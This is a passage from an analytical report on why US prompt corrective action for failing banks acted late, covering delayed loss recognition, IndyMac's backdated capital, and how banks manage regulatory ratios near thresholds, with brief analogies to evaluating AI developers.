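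By then, most of the capital on the books no longer existed. At 190 failed banks, the FDIC's advisers estimated that the market value of the assets was a median of 36 percent lower than the banks had reported. Regulators met the deadline, but the countdown had started too late because banks had been slow to record their losses.

The ladder also relies heavily on weak banks raising new capital, which is hardest in a crisis. The Federal Reserve blamed the high failure rate more on this difficulty than on PCA itself. Some people GAO interviewed thought PCA made raising capital even harder, since investors are reluctant to put money into a bank that regulators may soon close.

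### Late detection or late action?

A regulator can act late because it didn't see the problem or because it saw the problem and waited. The inspectors general reconstructed the histories of 120 failed banks, which lets us distinguish the two. The table shows the median number of days before failure that each step occurred, by the agency in charge. OTS is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress has since abolished.

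| Step | FDIC | Federal Reserve | OCC | OTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners identified the problem that later sank the bank | 886 | 1,211 | 1,060 | 2,159 |
| Regulator took informal action, such as obtaining a written promise from the board | 402 | 992 | 264 | 308 |
| Regulator gave the bank an overall rating of 4 or 5 | 269 | 340 | 261 | 274 |
| Regulator took formal, legally enforceable action | 104 | 280 | 232 | 244 |
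| Bank became undercapitalized | 115 | 106 | 82 | 100 |

Each number is a separate median, so the gaps between rows are only approximate, but the pattern is clear enough. At every agency, examiners typically found the problem more than two years before the bank failed, but most of that time had passed before the agency rated it a problem bank. At the FDIC, the median formal action came later than the median fall into undercapitalization.

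GAO found a similar pattern. Of 252 failed banks supervised by the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Enforcement was much less consistent. Of the 60 banks GAO reviewed that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action other than PCA until the last 180 days before failure, and 28 percent had faced none until the last 90. Among banks that failed later, these shares fell to about 22 and 8 percent, so regulators acted sooner once the crisis was obvious.

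One of GAO's case studies illustrates the delay. A bank was on its regulator's watch list by the end of 2007, and examiners had already given it a poor rating in at least one area. Its overall rating stayed at a satisfactory 2 until December 2008, when the regulator downgraded it straight to 4. The regulator took its first enforcement action at the end of June 2009. Three months later the bank was undercapitalized, and it eventually failed.

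Examiners often told the inspectors general that they had felt unable to do more while a bank's earnings and capital looked strong. Their ratings also gave more weight to a bank's current finances than to how well it was controlling its risks. In the inspectors general's samples, 86 percent of undercapitalized banks and 96 percent of other problem banks ended up under a formal order, but regulators tended to issue these orders after the banks' finances had deteriorated, much as they had in the 1980s.

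Hindsight makes this record look somewhat worse than it was. The inspectors general knew which banks had failed and searched old examination reports for the first mention of the cause. Examiners may have made the same criticisms of plenty of banks that survived. GAO's 82.5 percent also counts only failed banks, so it doesn't show how many sound ones were on the watch lists. The inspectors general identified 679 problem banks that never became undercapitalized during their review period, and only 25 of these had failed by the end of 2010. Regulators may have rescued many of the others, or most might have survived anyway.

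Regulators did detect some problems late. Of 292 failed banks, 65 percent skipped the middle rating of 3, usually because their overall rating fell sharply within a single quarter. In another of GAO's case studies, a bank was significantly undercapitalized by March 2009, but its regulator didn't put it on a watch list until September. In October its rating fell from 2 to 5. PCA seems to have been the backstop that regulators describe in this case, since the capital trigger identified the problem six months before the examiners did. The bank was still open in March 2011.

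For most of the failed banks, though, agency staff had already recorded the problem and no rule required anyone to do much about it, so better detection would not have been enough. Similarly, faster or more sensitive evaluations of AI models will achieve little if regulators can file the results and wait.

### Indicators that moved earlier than capital

GAO also tested whether other indicators would have given more warning. It took five financial ratios from research on the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s and added its own measure of how heavily a bank's loans were concentrated in a few sectors. It matched each failed bank with two healthy ones from the same state, then estimated how well the six indicators predicted failure over the next year.

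The table shows how much a bank's probability of failure changed when an indicator rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely banks differ. The changes are calculated for an average bank in the sample, which had a 2.8 percent chance of failing.

| Indicator | Change in probability of failure, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bad loans and repossessed property, as a share of assets | +5.0 |
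| Concentration of loans in a few sectors | +0.9 |
| Large certificates of deposit (a costly and unstable source of funds), as a share of liabilities | +0.3 |
| Securities, which a bank can sell quickly, as a share of liabilities | −0.5 |
| Earnings, as a share of assets | −0.7 |
| Capital, as a share of assets | −2.7 |

Bad loans had the largest effect, and an increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of failure from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Capital had the second-largest effect. But when GAO predicted failure over two years instead of one, the weight on capital in its basic model shrank by almost four-fifths, while the weight on bad loans grew by about half. Capital is good at identifying banks that are about to fail, but bad loans are better at identifying the ones that will fail later, while regulators still have time to act.

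In early 2007, bad loans were 1.3 percent of assets at the banks that would later fail and 0.6 percent at their healthy peers. A year later the figures had risen to 4.5 and 1.3 percent. Yet the banks that would later fail still reported a leverage ratio of about 9 percent at that point, well above the 5 percent needed for the top capital category.

The model also flagged banks that the capital triggers missed. In early 2008, it estimated an average failure risk of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without ever entering the lower categories, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. Examiners had given the banks that later failed an average rating of 2.13, barely worse than the 1.75 average for healthy banks.

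Concentration is partly a choice that managers make before any loan goes bad. In early 2008, commercial property made up 59 percent of lending at the failed banks and 39 percent at their peers. GAO checked whether its concentration measure only reflected exposure to the sector that crashed. Concentration still predicted failure among banks with the same exposure to commercial property, although the effect was smaller.

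These results call for caution because GAO tested the model on the same data it had used to estimate it, although the five ratios came from studies of an earlier crisis. The sample also contained one failed bank for every two healthy ones, whereas about 4 percent of all insured institutions failed. In real use, sound banks would therefore make up a much larger share of the banks flagged than they did in the sample.

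### What regulators did about it

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require early, forceful action against specific unsafe practices. It also asked them to consider raising the capital thresholds and adjusting those thresholds for each bank's risks. The inspectors general made a similar proposal and thought rapid asset growth was a clear candidate for a firm limit. Of the 29 people who completed GAO's survey, 23 wanted to modify PCA. Of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger for bad assets, 26 thought it would help. More than half of those surveyed were regulators.

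The agencies agreed to consider the idea but didn't much like it. The FDIC argued that capital has the advantage of applying to every bank and directly absorbing losses, and that triggers for liquidity, concentration or management could have unintended effects on the industry. The OCC said it would be extremely hard to capture everything that goes into a supervisor's judgement in a fixed rule. Regulators had some experience to support this, because in the 1990s they had tried to include concentration in the capital rules and couldn't find a reliable way to measure it.

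The difficulty is real, but the agencies probably overstated it. Examiners already had internal benchmarks for measures such as doubtful assets, and used them to justify lower ratings. During the crisis, the Treasury had also used numerical limits on bad loans and construction lending to decide which banks could receive government capital. If those limits were reliable enough for that decision, they could at least have supported a mild restriction at an early rung.

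The regulators discussed the options in January 2013 and set up a working group. According to GAO's record of the recommendation, by June 2015 they were still weighing the pros and cons and had added no trigger other than capital. GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented" because it had only asked the regulators to consider another trigger, but noted that it still favoured adding one. As of July 2026, the regulations still define the five categories by capital alone.

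In 2013 the agencies raised some capital thresholds, which should make those triggers take effect a little sooner, but they did not raise the threshold for the leverage ratio. In a 1996 study that the inspectors general cite, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that raising the leverage trigger from 4 to 5 percent would bring mandatory intervention closer to the time when examiners identify a problem bank.

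## Choosing the measure: why reported capital falls late

Raising a threshold brings intervention forward only if reported capital is already falling. At the banks that failed after 2007, reported capital often wasn't falling, even as bad loans increased. Recording a loss later than it occurred is called delayed loss recognition. It was caused partly by accounting rules and partly by bankers' reluctance to admit losses. Anyone designing a ladder needs to know how much each contributed, because a better accounting rule does little about reluctance.

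### From a bad loan to a lower capital ratio

Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a property developer, and the building's main tenant leaves in January. The dates and amounts below are made up, but the order of events is typical under the accounting rule that large US banks followed until 2020.

| When | What happens | Bank's capital |
|---|---|---|
| January | The tenant leaves, and the developer can no longer expect to repay in full | No change |
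| January to June | The developer keeps up the payments out of savings | No change |
| July | The developer misses a payment | No change |
| End of September | The loan is 90 days overdue, and the bank records a provision of $4 million | Falls by $4 million |
| End of October | The bank's quarterly report reaches the regulator | No change |
| March | The bank sells the building and writes off $4 million | No change |

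A provision is an expense a bank records for losses it expects. It reduces profit, and therefore capital, and the bank adds the amount to a reserve called the allowance. When the bank gives up on collecting a loan, it deducts the write-off (or charge-off) from the allowance. This doesn't reduce capital unless the allowance is too small and the bank has to top it up. Basu, Vitanza and Wang (2019) describe this sequence in *Asymmetric Loan Loss Provisioning* and note that banks usually class a loan as nonperforming once it is 90 days overdue, which is usually also when they consider a loss probable.

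So the loan goes bad in January and the regulator finds out in October. The bank could extend the delay by lending the developer enough to keep up the payments, so that the loan never becomes overdue.

The October figure may also be wrong. The FDIC's inspector general pointed out in *The Role of Prompt Corrective Action as Part of the Enforcement Process* (2003) that the FDIC fully verified reported capital only at examinations, which were 12 or 18 months apart. The inspector general reviewed 11 institutions, most of which had failed, and found nine cases where examiners had lowered the capital category the bank reported.

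### A bank with hidden losses

The made-up bank from earlier sections has assets of $1,000 million, risk-weighted assets of $500 million and capital of $80 million. Suppose a property slump cuts the value of its loans by $70 million at once, but the bank records only $10 million of the loss each quarter. The example keeps the earlier simplifying assumptions and also leaves out earnings and new lending.

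The bank's true capital is $10 million from the first day of the slump. That is about 1.1 percent of its true assets of $930 million, so it should be on the bottom rung. The table shows what it reports instead.

| End of quarter | Reported capital, $ million | Leverage ratio | Risk-based ratio | Reported category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7.1% | 14.3% | Well capitalized |
| 2 | 60 | 6.1% | 12.5% | Well capitalized |
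| 3 | 50 | 5.2% | 10.6% | Well capitalized |
| 4 | 40 | 4.2% | 8.7% | Adequately capitalized |
| 5 | 30 | 3.2% | 6.7% | Undercapitalized |
| 6 | 20 | 2.1% | 4.5% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 7 | 10 | 1.1% | 2.3% | Critically undercapitalized |

At the end of the third quarter, section 38 would still let the bank pay its owners a dividend of $11 million, which is more than its actual capital. After a year, the bank still reports enough capital to count as adequately capitalized, so the regulator has no duty to act. Most of the mandatory restrictions start after fifteen months, and the 90-day deadline starts after twenty-one.

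### Three ways to value a loan

Under the incurred-loss rule, a bank recorded a loss only if it was probable (which accountants usually read as more than 50 percent likely) and resulted from a past event. The rule made it harder for banks to set aside too much in good years and use the excess to raise reported profits in bad ones. US regulators began enforcing it more strictly in 1999. Basu and colleagues think this probably made banks record losses later, since many had been using something closer to expected losses.

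After the financial crisis, accounting bodies replaced the rule with two expected-loss rules. The international standard, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. It requires a bank to record the losses it expects from defaults in the next twelve months, or over the loan's life once the risk of default has risen significantly. The US standard, CECL (current expected credit loss), requires banks to record expected lifetime losses from the start. It took effect in 2020 for most large listed banks and in 2023 for the others.

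A third approach is to use market value, meaning what a buyer would pay for the loan today.

Another made-up bank has just lent $1 million to each of 100 firms for five years at 5 percent interest, with the principal due at the end. It expects two firms to default eventually, with an even chance that one does so in the first year, and each default costs it half the loan. The table shows the total loss on its books under each approach, ignoring discounting under the accounting rules.

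| Loss recorded, $ million | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has just made the loans | Little or none | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| A recession looms and the bank now expects six defaults, but nobody has missed a payment | Little or none | Up to 3 | 3 | 2 or more |
| The outlook for defaults is unchanged, but interest rates on such loans rise to 7 percent | Little or none | 0.25 | 1 | About 8 |

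The market-value column starts at zero because the interest on the loans already compensates a buyer for the two expected defaults. Both expected-loss rules count only losses from borrowers who may not repay, so in the last row they leave out the fall in value of a sound loan that pays 5 percent when new loans pay 7.

### Did the rule cause the delay, or did the banks?

Share prices fell long before reported capital did. *A Q-Theory of Banks* (Begenau, Bigio and colleagues, 2024) found that the market value of listed US bank holding companies fell by more than 54 percent after inflation between the third quarter of 2007 and the end of 2008, while their total book equity barely moved. Some of that fall was general panic, since the S&P 500 fell 42 percent. But banks with a low market value relative to book value also tended to earn less over the following year, even when they reported similar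 capital ratios, so investors had information that the ratios did not reflect.

Huizinga and Laeven (2012), in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, compared the discounts implied by bank share prices with those in the accounts to see which assets investors distrusted. They concluded that US banks, particularly the bigger ones, overstated the value of property-related assets. Banks with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities set aside less for bad loans. Distressed banks also used their discretion in classifying those securities to make their books look better.

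Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020), in *Accounting for Financial Stability*, measured the shortfall by comparing banks' allowances at the end of 2008 with the loan losses that analysts and a government stress test predicted a few months later. At 15 large US banks, the predicted losses were typically about three times the allowance. Across 237 listed banks, they averaged 5.2 times the allowance, although that figure is rougher because it mostly uses the same loss rates for every bank. For the median large bank, the predicted losses were only 9 percent higher than its actual write-offs over the next three years.

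The shortfall doesn't prove that banks broke the rules, because the incurred-loss rule kept them from recording many losses that analysts could foresee. But banks could still warn investors about those losses in a separate filing. Bischof and colleagues searched the 2007 and 2008 filings of 911 financial institutions and found such warnings from only 23. None came in the second half of 2008, when the recession was obvious.

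Their best evidence comes from Europe. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the loans of 130 banks as it prepared to supervise the largest ones directly. It applied the incurred-loss rule then in force, so banks could not blame the rule for any shortfall the review found. The review raised provisions at 112 of the 130 banks. Among the banks with enough data to compare, the adjustments tended to be larger at those with low capital.

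That last result is a problem for a ladder because a bank just above a threshold has the most to lose from recording a loss. The trigger gives the bank a reason to delay recording it, even if the bank never deliberately manipulates its accounts.

### Did expected-loss rules bring recognition forward?

On paper they did, as the recession row in the table shows, but it is less clear whether they do so in a crisis. Bischof and colleagues, writing a few months after CECL took effect, thought it was too early to say and doubted that a new rule would be enough without stricter enforcement. Expected losses depend on forecasts, and a banker reluctant to report losses can distort a forecast more easily than a record of missed payments.

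The pandemic soon tested the rules. In March 2020 the ECB gave banks guidance that let them record as few losses as IFRS 9 allowed, according to the think tank Bruegel. It also interpreted the treatment of overdue loans in the banks' favour. The ECB had decent reasons, since nobody knew how long the shutdowns would last or how much governments would spend to support borrowers. But an expected-loss rule gives early warning only if regulators are willing to have banks record losses early.

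The ECB was responding to the main objection to these rules, that they deepen downturns. When the economic outlook worsens, every bank must record losses on loans that borrowers are still repaying. Capital falls across the industry just as new capital becomes expensive, so banks lend less and the recession gets worse.

Supporters of prompt recognition reply that delay is worse, because the hidden losses surface in the middle of a recession. Bushman and Williams (2012), in *Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks*, tested this with US data from 1993 to 2009. They scored each bank on whether its provisions moved with or ahead of its bad loans, or only followed them. They also estimated how far the market value of each bank's assets would fall in a very bad week, one with only a 1 percent chance of a larger fall. In recessions, the estimated fall was about half a percentage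 point larger at the half of banks that were slower to provision, after allowing for factors such as size, capital and loan mix. They stressed that this association might not be causal.

The result has not held up well. When a bank writes off many loans, its stock of bad loans shrinks even as its losses mount, which distorts the score. Basu and colleagues closely reproduced the recession result from a later version of the study, then corrected the score in three ways. The link lost statistical significance under all three corrections, and its sign reversed under one. Other researchers still find harm from delay. In work described by Columbia Business School, Kim argues that banks with hidden losses cut mortgage lending in a crisis, which pushes house prices down further.

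Begenau and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, delayed loss recognition lets a bank that has suffered losses shrink gradually instead of cutting its lending at once, but it also lets badly damaged banks take too much risk. The best permanent policy in the model combines much faster loss recognition with slightly lower capital requirements. In a crisis, however, they would rather relax the accounting rules than the capital requirements, because relaxing the accounting rules helps only the banks with losses.

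This last suggestion seems wrong for a ladder. It would hide losses at the banks the triggers are supposed to catch, and the model assumes that banks don't manipulate their accounts. If regulators want to be lenient with banks in a recession, they can openly suspend a restriction and keep the measurement accurate.

### Losses from higher interest rates

From March 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, which reduced the value of older loans and bonds. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated the losses from each bank's report of when its loans and securities matured or changed their interest rates, and from the price changes of traded funds and bond indexes with similar maturities. They estimated that by March 2023 US bank assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their book value. The average bank's assets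 had lost 10 percent, and the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost about 20 percent or more.

The total was roughly as large as all the capital in the banking system, and most of it never showed up in the capital ratios. Banks do not mark ordinary loans to market. US rules also let all but the largest banking groups choose to keep changes in the value of certain bonds out of regulatory capital. Bischof and colleagues found that banks whose regulatory capital was shielded in this way were less likely to respond to such losses by cutting dividends, shrinking or raising capital.

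Unrecorded losses alone do not show that most of these banks were insolvent. Many depositors accept low interest even when market rates rise, so a bank's deposits become more valuable to it as its old loans become less so. That gain disappears if the depositors leave, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. About 500 banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank in proportion to their assets. NBER's *The Fed's Monetary Tightening and the Risk Levels of US Banks*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that nearly 200 of 4,844 banks were exposed to runs. By early 2024 only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues had identified as vulnerable had failed, though government support after the first failures may have saved some.

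A ladder that marked only assets to market in March 2023 would have put a large part of the industry on the lower rungs, including many banks that turned out to be fine. A market-value measure also needs to include deposits, whose value depends on whether customers stay.

### Raising the thresholds

The experts GAO surveyed in 2011 ranked higher capital thresholds second among their options for improving the US ladder, behind adding a measure of each bank's risk. Higher thresholds are easy to write into law, but they gain little time. The bank with hidden losses reports a leverage ratio that falls by about one percentage point each quarter, so moving the "undercapitalized" trigger from 4 to 5 percent would bring the restrictions forward by only one quarter, from month fifteen to month twelve. Catching the bank in the first quarter would require a trigger above 7 percent, which would also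 restrict sound banks holding 7 percent.

If the bank recorded no losses until examiners forced it to, a 5 percent trigger would gain no time. Even so, a good reason to have higher thresholds is that they leave more capital to absorb hidden losses when those losses surface.

### Using market prices as triggers

Share prices change daily, and bankers can't delay the changes. In a 2023 commentary, Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, proposed adding market capitalization (the total value of a bank's shares) to the triggers. It suggested looking for slow declines well below book value, or sudden stress at banks that investors consider risky. It conceded that a drop alone may mean little. For example, shares in many regional banks plunged after the sale of First Republic Bank in May 2023, then rebounded that Friday.

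Most banks have no share price to watch. Bischof and colleagues found filings from only 306 listed holding companies in 2008, while the country had thousands of insured banks. Share prices may also be least informative for the weakest banks. *Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis* (2009), an earlier version of Huizinga and Laeven's paper, found that investors discounted the assets of distressed banks less. Huizinga and Laeven attributed this to shareholders in such banks benefiting most from the government safety net.

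A deeper problem is that a price that triggers action also reflects the action investors expect. Suppose a regulator must intervene whenever a bank's shares are worth less than $30 million in total. The shares would be worth $20 million if the bank were left alone and $40 million if the regulator removed its reckless managers. If investors expect the regulator to step in, they bid the shares up to $40 million, the trigger isn't met and the managers stay. If they expect no intervention, the shares fall to $20 million and the regulator has to act. Investors are wrong in both cases, so there is no price at which their expectations are correct.

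Intervention that hurts shareholders causes the opposite problem. Suppose a second bank's shares would be worth $35 million without intervention, but $15 million if the regulator forced it to sell new shares cheaply. At $35 million the regulator does nothing, and the price is accurate. But if a rumour makes investors fear intervention, the price could drop to $15 million, and the regulator would then have to intervene, proving the fear correct and putting a viable bank on the ladder.

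Regulators can avoid this problem by making a fall in share price trigger an examination instead of a restriction. An examination by itself changes the value of the shares much less, so investors have less reason to bet on it. The examiners can also find out whether the market was right.

### Letting supervisors value the loans

Examiners can see loan files that investors can't, and the ECB's review shows how much they can find. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* examines inspections of banks that kept lending to firms with little hope of recovery. Inspectors made the banks write down their loans and take the losses out of capital. The banks then cut back on this lending, apparently because it had become more expensive and not because they feared another inspection.

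Such reviews are slow and expensive, so supervisors can't do them every quarter for every bank. A ladder could include cheaper signals, such as rapid growth, rising late payments or a falling share price, that supervisors use to decide which banks to review first.

The supervisor's own incentives are a harder problem. A regulator who must act on low capital, and who also decides what the loans are worth, can still delay by leaving the valuation unchanged. Thrift regulators did much the same in the 1980s when they loosened their accounting rules. The ECB had less reason to be lenient in 2014, because it was about to take over supervision of the banks and had no record of its own to defend. A ladder could preserve some of that advantage by assigning valuations to an office that has not supervised the bank and does not decide what happens to it next.

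## Protecting the measure: how banks manage ratios near a threshold

An independent office can't value every bank's loans every quarter, so between visits regulators depend on what banks report. Even honestly prepared accounts show losses late. The problem is worse when a bank is close to a threshold, because its managers know exactly how much better the reported ratio needs to look.

After losing $34 million, the made-up bank from earlier sections has $46 million of capital, $966 million of assets and $466 million of risk-weighted assets. It narrowly misses the 5 percent leverage ratio and 10 percent risk-based ratio it needs to be well capitalized. The table shows three ways for it to get back above both thresholds by the end of the quarter.

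| What the bank does | Reported leverage ratio | Reported risk-based ratio | Actual capital, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 9.9% | 46 |
| Sells $2.5 million of new shares and keeps the cash | 5.0% | 10.4% | 48.5 |
| Sells $46 million of loans at book value and repays debt | 5.0% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Leaves $2.5 million of losses off its books | 5.0% | 10.4% | 46 |

Selling new shares gives the insurer more protection. Selling loans may help too, since a smaller bank can lose less money, but the loans that are easiest to sell at book value are usually the good ones. Leaving losses out of its accounts helps only the bank's owners and managers, with no downside for them that quarter.

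The FDIC inspector general's 2003 audit, *The Role of Prompt Corrective Action as Part of the Enforcement Process*, has examples of all three. The directors of the Bank of Sierra Blanca in Texas added capital three times over nine months. The money absorbed losses, but it also helped keep the failing bank open for 17 months after the FDIC's first directive, and the bank was insolvent when it closed. The Bank of Honolulu kept its ratios up by selling assets. In June 2000 it reported that it was well capitalized, but examiners found it significantly undercapitalized, and it closed that October.

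When examiners at these banks corrected a reported category, they moved it down by two or more levels about 71 percent of the time. Three banks that had reported themselves well capitalized were critically undercapitalized. Most of the banks in the audit had failed, so the average bank's reports were surely more accurate, but failing banks are the ones a ladder is meant to catch.

### IndyMac's $18 million

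IndyMac, a thrift in Pasadena, California, made mortgages, often without checking the borrower's income, and sold them to investors. It grew this way from nearly $5 billion of assets in 2000 to more than $30 billion in early 2008. In the second half of 2007, investors stopped buying the mortgages. IndyMac turned to brokered deposits, which rose from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). It could take these deposits freely only while it was well capitalized, so its funding depended on keeping its risk-based capital ratio at or above 10 percent.

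In spring 2008, IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections to the first-quarter accounts that would have put the bank's capital ratio below 10 percent. On May 9, IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the auditor and the western regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the bank's regulator. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record capital that its parent company was contributing in May as if it had arrived by March 31. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay well capitalized.

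The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) concluded that this broke accounting rules, because when the quarter ended the parent had not given IndyMac a binding promise to pay. The director had approved the entry without asking for any documents, and the auditor accepted it only because the regulator had approved it.

IndyMac reported a ratio of 10.26 percent. In the same filing, it disclosed that the ratio would have been 9.27 percent if it had applied April's downgrades of its mortgage securities to the March accounts. The inspector general thought OTS should have used this disclosure to lower IndyMac's category in May. OTS lowered it on July 1 and closed the thrift ten days later, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

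The backdating accounts for very little of that cost. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* puts the cost of the delay at tens of millions of dollars for the FDIC and uninsured depositors. An honest report would have moved IndyMac down only one rung, to adequately capitalized.

The designer of a ladder should worry that the supervisor helped with the backdating. OTS found five other thrifts that had backdated capital. At one of them, OTS's own senior deputy director had ordered it. That thrift was above 10 percent anyway, but OTS had told it the month before to hold 15 percent, so OTS was apparently helping the thrift toward a target OTS had just set. At another, OTS objected, but the managers went ahead and OTS let the figure stand. OTS made only one of the six thrifts restate its accounts.

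The people involved probably thought they were acting responsibly. The chief financial officer of the thrift that ignored OTS's objection had warned examiners that reporting a lower category could cause a liquidity crisis. In April 2008 IndyMac's lead examiner worried that formal enforcement action, which is public, would make it harder for the thrift to raise capital. Both fears were plausible. A supervisor will be tempted to help a bank stay above a threshold if falling below it can itself cause the bank to fail.

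The IndyMac entry came to light because people outside OTS read the auditor's papers after the failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing them, and the FDIC's inspector general passed the relevant page to the Treasury's inspector general.

### Telling caution from distortion

When many banks report ratios just above 10 percent, economists call the pattern bunching. Bunching alone isn't evidence of cheating, because Section 38 is supposed to make banks keep a margin above the thresholds. A bank that issues shares to reach 10.4 percent looks the same in the data as one that hides a loss to get there. To tell them apart, researchers need something to compare the reported ratios with.

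One way to check a bank's estimate of a loan's risk is to compare it with other banks' estimates for the same loan. Under the international rules known as Basel II, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to calculate risk-weighted assets, so a lower estimate meant a higher capital ratio. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined large corporate loans that several banks had made jointly. It compared each quarterly estimate from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

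One bank's estimates of the probability of default averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their tier 1 ratio was lower. The risk-weight formula is sensitive to small differences. Cutting the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5 to 0.8 percent reduces its risk weight from 90 to 75 percent, and so reduces the capital the bank needs against it by a sixth.

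Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that the same bank gave lower risk estimates when its capital ratio was lower. This makes it less likely that banks with little capital are simply more optimistic and hold less capital because they see less risk. The pattern was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that their lending decisions drew on information missing from their reports.

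This is good evidence of bias, but it shows only that some banks gave lower estimates than others, and the median bank could be wrong too. Plosser and Santos cite a study in which Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates with actual defaults. Banks gave lower probabilities of default to loans whose capital charge depended on the bank's own model than to loans under a standard formula, yet the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often. Plosser and Santos reached the same conclusion in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), the published version of their 2014 study.

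Trading losses allow a quicker check against actual results. A bank with a large trading business reports its value-at-risk, the daily loss it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, and regulators set its capital for trading risk as a multiple of that number. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the reported number is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate should be the same for riskier banks, because they should report a higher value-at-risk.

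Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these exceptions in 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter, close to what it should be, but it rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them.

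Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test an innocent explanation, that some banks had bad models and the crisis hurt both their capital and their forecasts. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in a green zone. A fifth puts it in a yellow zone, with closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital multiple. A bank that has just crossed the line has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught, so it has less reason to be careful. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but the difference in quality is probably too small to explain that gap.

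The timing of changes in a bank's balance sheet can also reveal that it is managing its ratios. Banks borrow cash for short periods through repos, in which they sell securities and agree to buy them back. The cash enlarges the balance sheet and lowers the leverage ratio. In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues tracked the daily repos of 36 large euro area banks from 2016 to 2021. The volume on the banks' balance sheets fell by about 12.5 percent, or €66 billion, before the end of each quarter, and by up to 25 percent before the end of the year.

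Two-week repos started to shrink ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two. Banks avoided the contracts that would still be on their books when they had to report. The drop was larger at banks with low leverage ratios but not at banks with low risk-weighted ratios, which makes sense because cash has a risk weight of zero and so repos don't affect that measure. The banks' reports were accurate, since the banks were smaller on the reporting date, but a cautious bank would have stayed smaller afterwards.

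Managing a ratio can also do damage outside the bank. *When Losses Turn into Loans* (Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, 2023) uses a surprise intervention by the European Banking Authority, which affected some banks in Portugal during a downturn, to study what banks do when they suddenly fall short of a capital requirement. The affected banks cut lending overall but shifted credit towards distressed firms on whose loans they had underreported losses, presumably to put off recording those losses. The paper estimates that the resulting misuse of resources accounts for about 22 percent of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012. That estimate depends on more assumptions than the lending result does, but if it is even roughly right, a requirement meant to make banks safer seriously harmed the economy.

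### Countermeasures and their limits

**Floors under banks' own models.** An output floor stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below a set share of what a standard formula gives. Suppose the formula gives $1,000 million for a portfolio, an unbiased model gives $850 million, and the floor is 70 percent. The bank can't report less than $700 million, however low its model's estimate. At an 8 percent capital requirement, understating risk can reduce the capital it must hold by at most $12 million.

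A floor therefore limits the distortion without ending it. Once the floor binds, the bank needs the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one with the same standard weight, which encourages it to choose the risky one. The floor also protects only the ratio's denominator, so it would have made no difference to IndyMac's $18 million, which was in the numerator.

**Surprise examinations.** A bank can't tidy up its balance sheet for an examination date it doesn't know, and an AI developer can't prepare for its evaluators if it doesn't know which week they are coming. Unannounced visits are expensive, but regulators can aim them at banks just above a threshold and can find suspicious cases without much work. OTS found its five extra thrifts by searching for amended reports. Of 241 amendments that changed equity in fiscal 2008, 82 increased it, and staff only had to look closely at those.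 But surprise doesn't help if the examiner reports to an official who is willing to approve the distortion, which is another reason to use an independent office.

Averaging assets over the quarter makes quarter-end adjustments much less effective. Suppose a bank has $48 million of capital and $1,000 million of assets, but cuts its assets to $900 million for the last two days of a 90-day quarter. Its leverage ratio is 5.3 percent using assets on the final day and 4.8 percent using the daily average. The US leverage ratio already uses average assets. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed replacing some of the year-end figures that determine how much extra capital the largest US banks must hold with annual averages. By December 1 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize that framework, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears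 Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

An average is slow to reflect a real change. This drawback is tolerable for assets, but averaging capital would be a mistake, because a bank that lost half its capital in the last week of a quarter would look almost unharmed.

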